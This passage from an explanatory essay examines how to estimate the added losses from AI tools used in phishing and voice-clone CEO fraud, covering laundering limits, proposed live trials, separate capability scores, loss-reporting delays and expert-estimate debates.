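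Estimating those figures is the hard part. Jackson and colleagues found that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities. They also warn that security companies may overstate threats such as phishing to increase demand for their products. One industry group counted about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of chatbots from other changes over those five years.

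The choice of the final node also matters, because an opened email doesn't mean that money was stolen. Phishing complaints to the FBI in 2024 involved an average loss of only about $360, although some phishing leads to larger losses that the FBI counts under other crimes. For CEO fraud, the network would also need nodes for whether the employee believes the message, the company approves the payment, the bank's checks stop it and the criminals cash out.

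Jackson and colleagues also criticise companies for comparing each new model with existing AI rather than with a world without AI. If a company allows each new model to raise losses by up to 20%, ten models in a row could each raise them by 10% without breaking the limit, and losses would end up 2.6 times as high as before the first model.

### Why one test result can fit very different losses

A calculation with invented multipliers shows what these methods can miss. BEC losses are about $3 billion a year. Suppose that a new AI tool triples the number of attempts and makes each one 1.5 times as likely to succeed, while the average theft stays the same. Multiplying the factors gives

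$3 billion × 3 × 1.5 = $13.5 billion

But thieves keep only what they can launder. If launderers were already working at full capacity and that capacity grows by half, losses can't exceed $3 billion × 1.5, or $4.5 billion. More generally, yearly losses are

$3 billion × min(a × s, g / u)

where a is the growth in attempts, s the growth in the success rate, g the growth in cash-out capacity, and u the share of that capacity in use at the start. The table keeps a at 3, s at 1.5 and g at 1.5.

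| Share of cash-out capacity in use at the start | Yearly losses | Added by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Half | $9 billion | $6 billion |
| A third or less | $13.5 billion | $10.5 billion |

If the risk threshold were $5 billion in added losses, the tool would be acceptable in the first row and unacceptable in the other two. A laboratory would get the same test results in all three rows. The appropriate capability threshold therefore depends on a quantity that no test of the model can measure.

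The real value of u is unknown but probably higher for newcomers than for established groups. Police could look for signs of a shortage, such as launderers charging higher commissions as thefts increase.

The calculation also helps separate the effect of the voice from that of the rest of the tool. Voice conversion might raise the success rate, but it wouldn't triple the attempts, because a person still has to make every call. Murray and colleagues divide credit among factors in proportion to their logarithms, which suits factors that multiply. By that method, attempts account for log 3 / log 4.5, or 73%, of the growth to $13.5 billion, and the better success rate accounts for 27%.

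That division no longer works in the first row, because either improvement alone would bring losses to the $4.5 billion ceiling. Safeguards that removed only one of them would not reduce losses.

### Tests that would come closer to harm

The randomised trial of a cloned voice should also include a group of professional impressionists, because the listening studies included none. Comparing them with ordinary callers who use the cloner would show whether the software beats the best mimics on a live call. The trial should measure the share of people who authorise a payment, not how many find the voice realistic.

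Criminals choose a plan to suit their tools, so a fixed script can understate or overstate what a tool adds. A broader trial would give the AI tool to half of the teams and let every team plan its own attack on companies that had agreed to take part. Each team would have several days and $1,000, the resources of the amateur in the phishing scenario. Including both novices and experienced security testers would show whether the tool enables novices to carry out attacks or makes skilled attackers more effective.

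Suppose the tool raises the novices' success rate from 1% to 4% and the experienced teams' from 6% to 7%. Detecting the first difference would take about 420 attempts in each group, and detecting the second about 9,500. Attempts by the same team are also likely to succeed or fail together, which would raise both numbers. Such trials could therefore reveal a large gain for beginners but would probably miss a small one for experts. Murray and colleagues regard such controlled comparisons as the ideal evidence, but note that they are costly and can only measure systems that already exist.

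An evaluation should score each ability separately, because a single score for "fraud capability" would not show which part of a system matters. Testers could report separate scores for likeness to the target, response delay, conversation, research on victims, translation and payment handling. They could then change one part at a time, for example by giving a language model first a stock voice and then a cloned one. If losses depend mainly on conversation, restricting voice cloners would do little to reduce them.

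Separate scores would also add a measure of deception, which Murray and colleagues' method now lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write out specific attack scenarios and look for the stages where AI help would be necessary or a major advantage. A developer that did this for CEO fraud would know which scores to watch.

Cash-out capacity and defences lie outside the model, so regulators also need evidence from outside it. They could reopen the assessment of a tool when the number of thefts involving it passes a set threshold. Counting cases would work better than adding up losses, because a single large theft can distort a yearly total. In 2025, the FBI received 135 business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI. If such complaints arrive independently, the yearly count would typically vary by about 12 through chance, so a rise to 270 would clearly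 show that something had changed.

The change might only be that more victims had started to mention AI, which regulators could check against banks' own records of impersonation cases.

### Are expert guesses good enough?

Experts still have to fill the remaining gaps with guesses, which are weak evidence. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a later post by SaferAI about its cybercrime model, reports that nobody has yet checked the model against real incidents. Estimating a single scenario with human experts took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

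A commenter on the post questioned estimating small parts and multiplying them. The model treats its factors as independent and keeps defences fixed, so it leaves out that many more criminals will try an attack if it becomes very profitable, and that defenders will improve their defences if they lose a great deal of money. The commenter thought that asking experts directly for the total damage would probably give a better answer. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a question about the total may lead each of them to imagine a different scenario. The commenter was unconvinced, arguing that if experts agree on the parts but not on the total, the organisers' choice of model is hiding the disagreement.

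The laundering example supports the commenter, because multiplying attempts by success ignores the limit laundering puts on damage, while an expert who knew the criminal market might account for it. But a single estimate of total damage wouldn't show whether to restrict the voice, the language model or the launderers. SaferAI hopes eventually to use both kinds of estimate and check one against the other, which seems better.

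The post also defends imperfect numbers with an example from nuclear power. In 1975, an American study called WASH-1400 made the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the major failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident later that year began with such an event. Because the estimates were written down, critics could attack and correct specific assumptions. Fraud researchers could learn faster than nuclear engineers did, because they can compare each year's forecast with new losses.

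### Would loss data arrive too late?

The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, about 15 months after the earliest thefts they cover. If losses to live impersonation started at $42 million a year and doubled every year, after 15 months they would be running at about $100 million a year. Quarterly reports from banks would shorten the delay, but some victims would still notice the theft late or never report it.

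Waiting for the first losses would be indefensible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. It is more reasonable for fraud, because in this example a delay of a year or so costs tens of millions of dollars and leaves time to respond. That reasoning would not hold for a voice cloner used against banks that accept a voice as a password, so regulators would have to test such a tool before anyone lost money.

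### Who would test a small voice model?

The makers of small voice models may run no tests. Even large AI developers don't always publish safety frameworks. When Jackson and colleagues did their analysis, six companies that had promised one, including Mistral AI, had not yet published it, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published nor promised one. A small company that sells voice cloning for $5 a month has less money for testing and, under most present rules, no duty to do it.

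Testers don't need the maker's help to evaluate a product that anyone can buy. A government institute, a bank or a consumer group could subscribe to the service, clone the voices of volunteers and run the live trial itself. The result wouldn't force the maker to add safeguards, and nobody could withdraw a model that people had already downloaded, but it would still be useful to the people who receive the calls. A bank that learns that a $5 service can fool its staff can stop accepting a familiar voice as authority for a payment.
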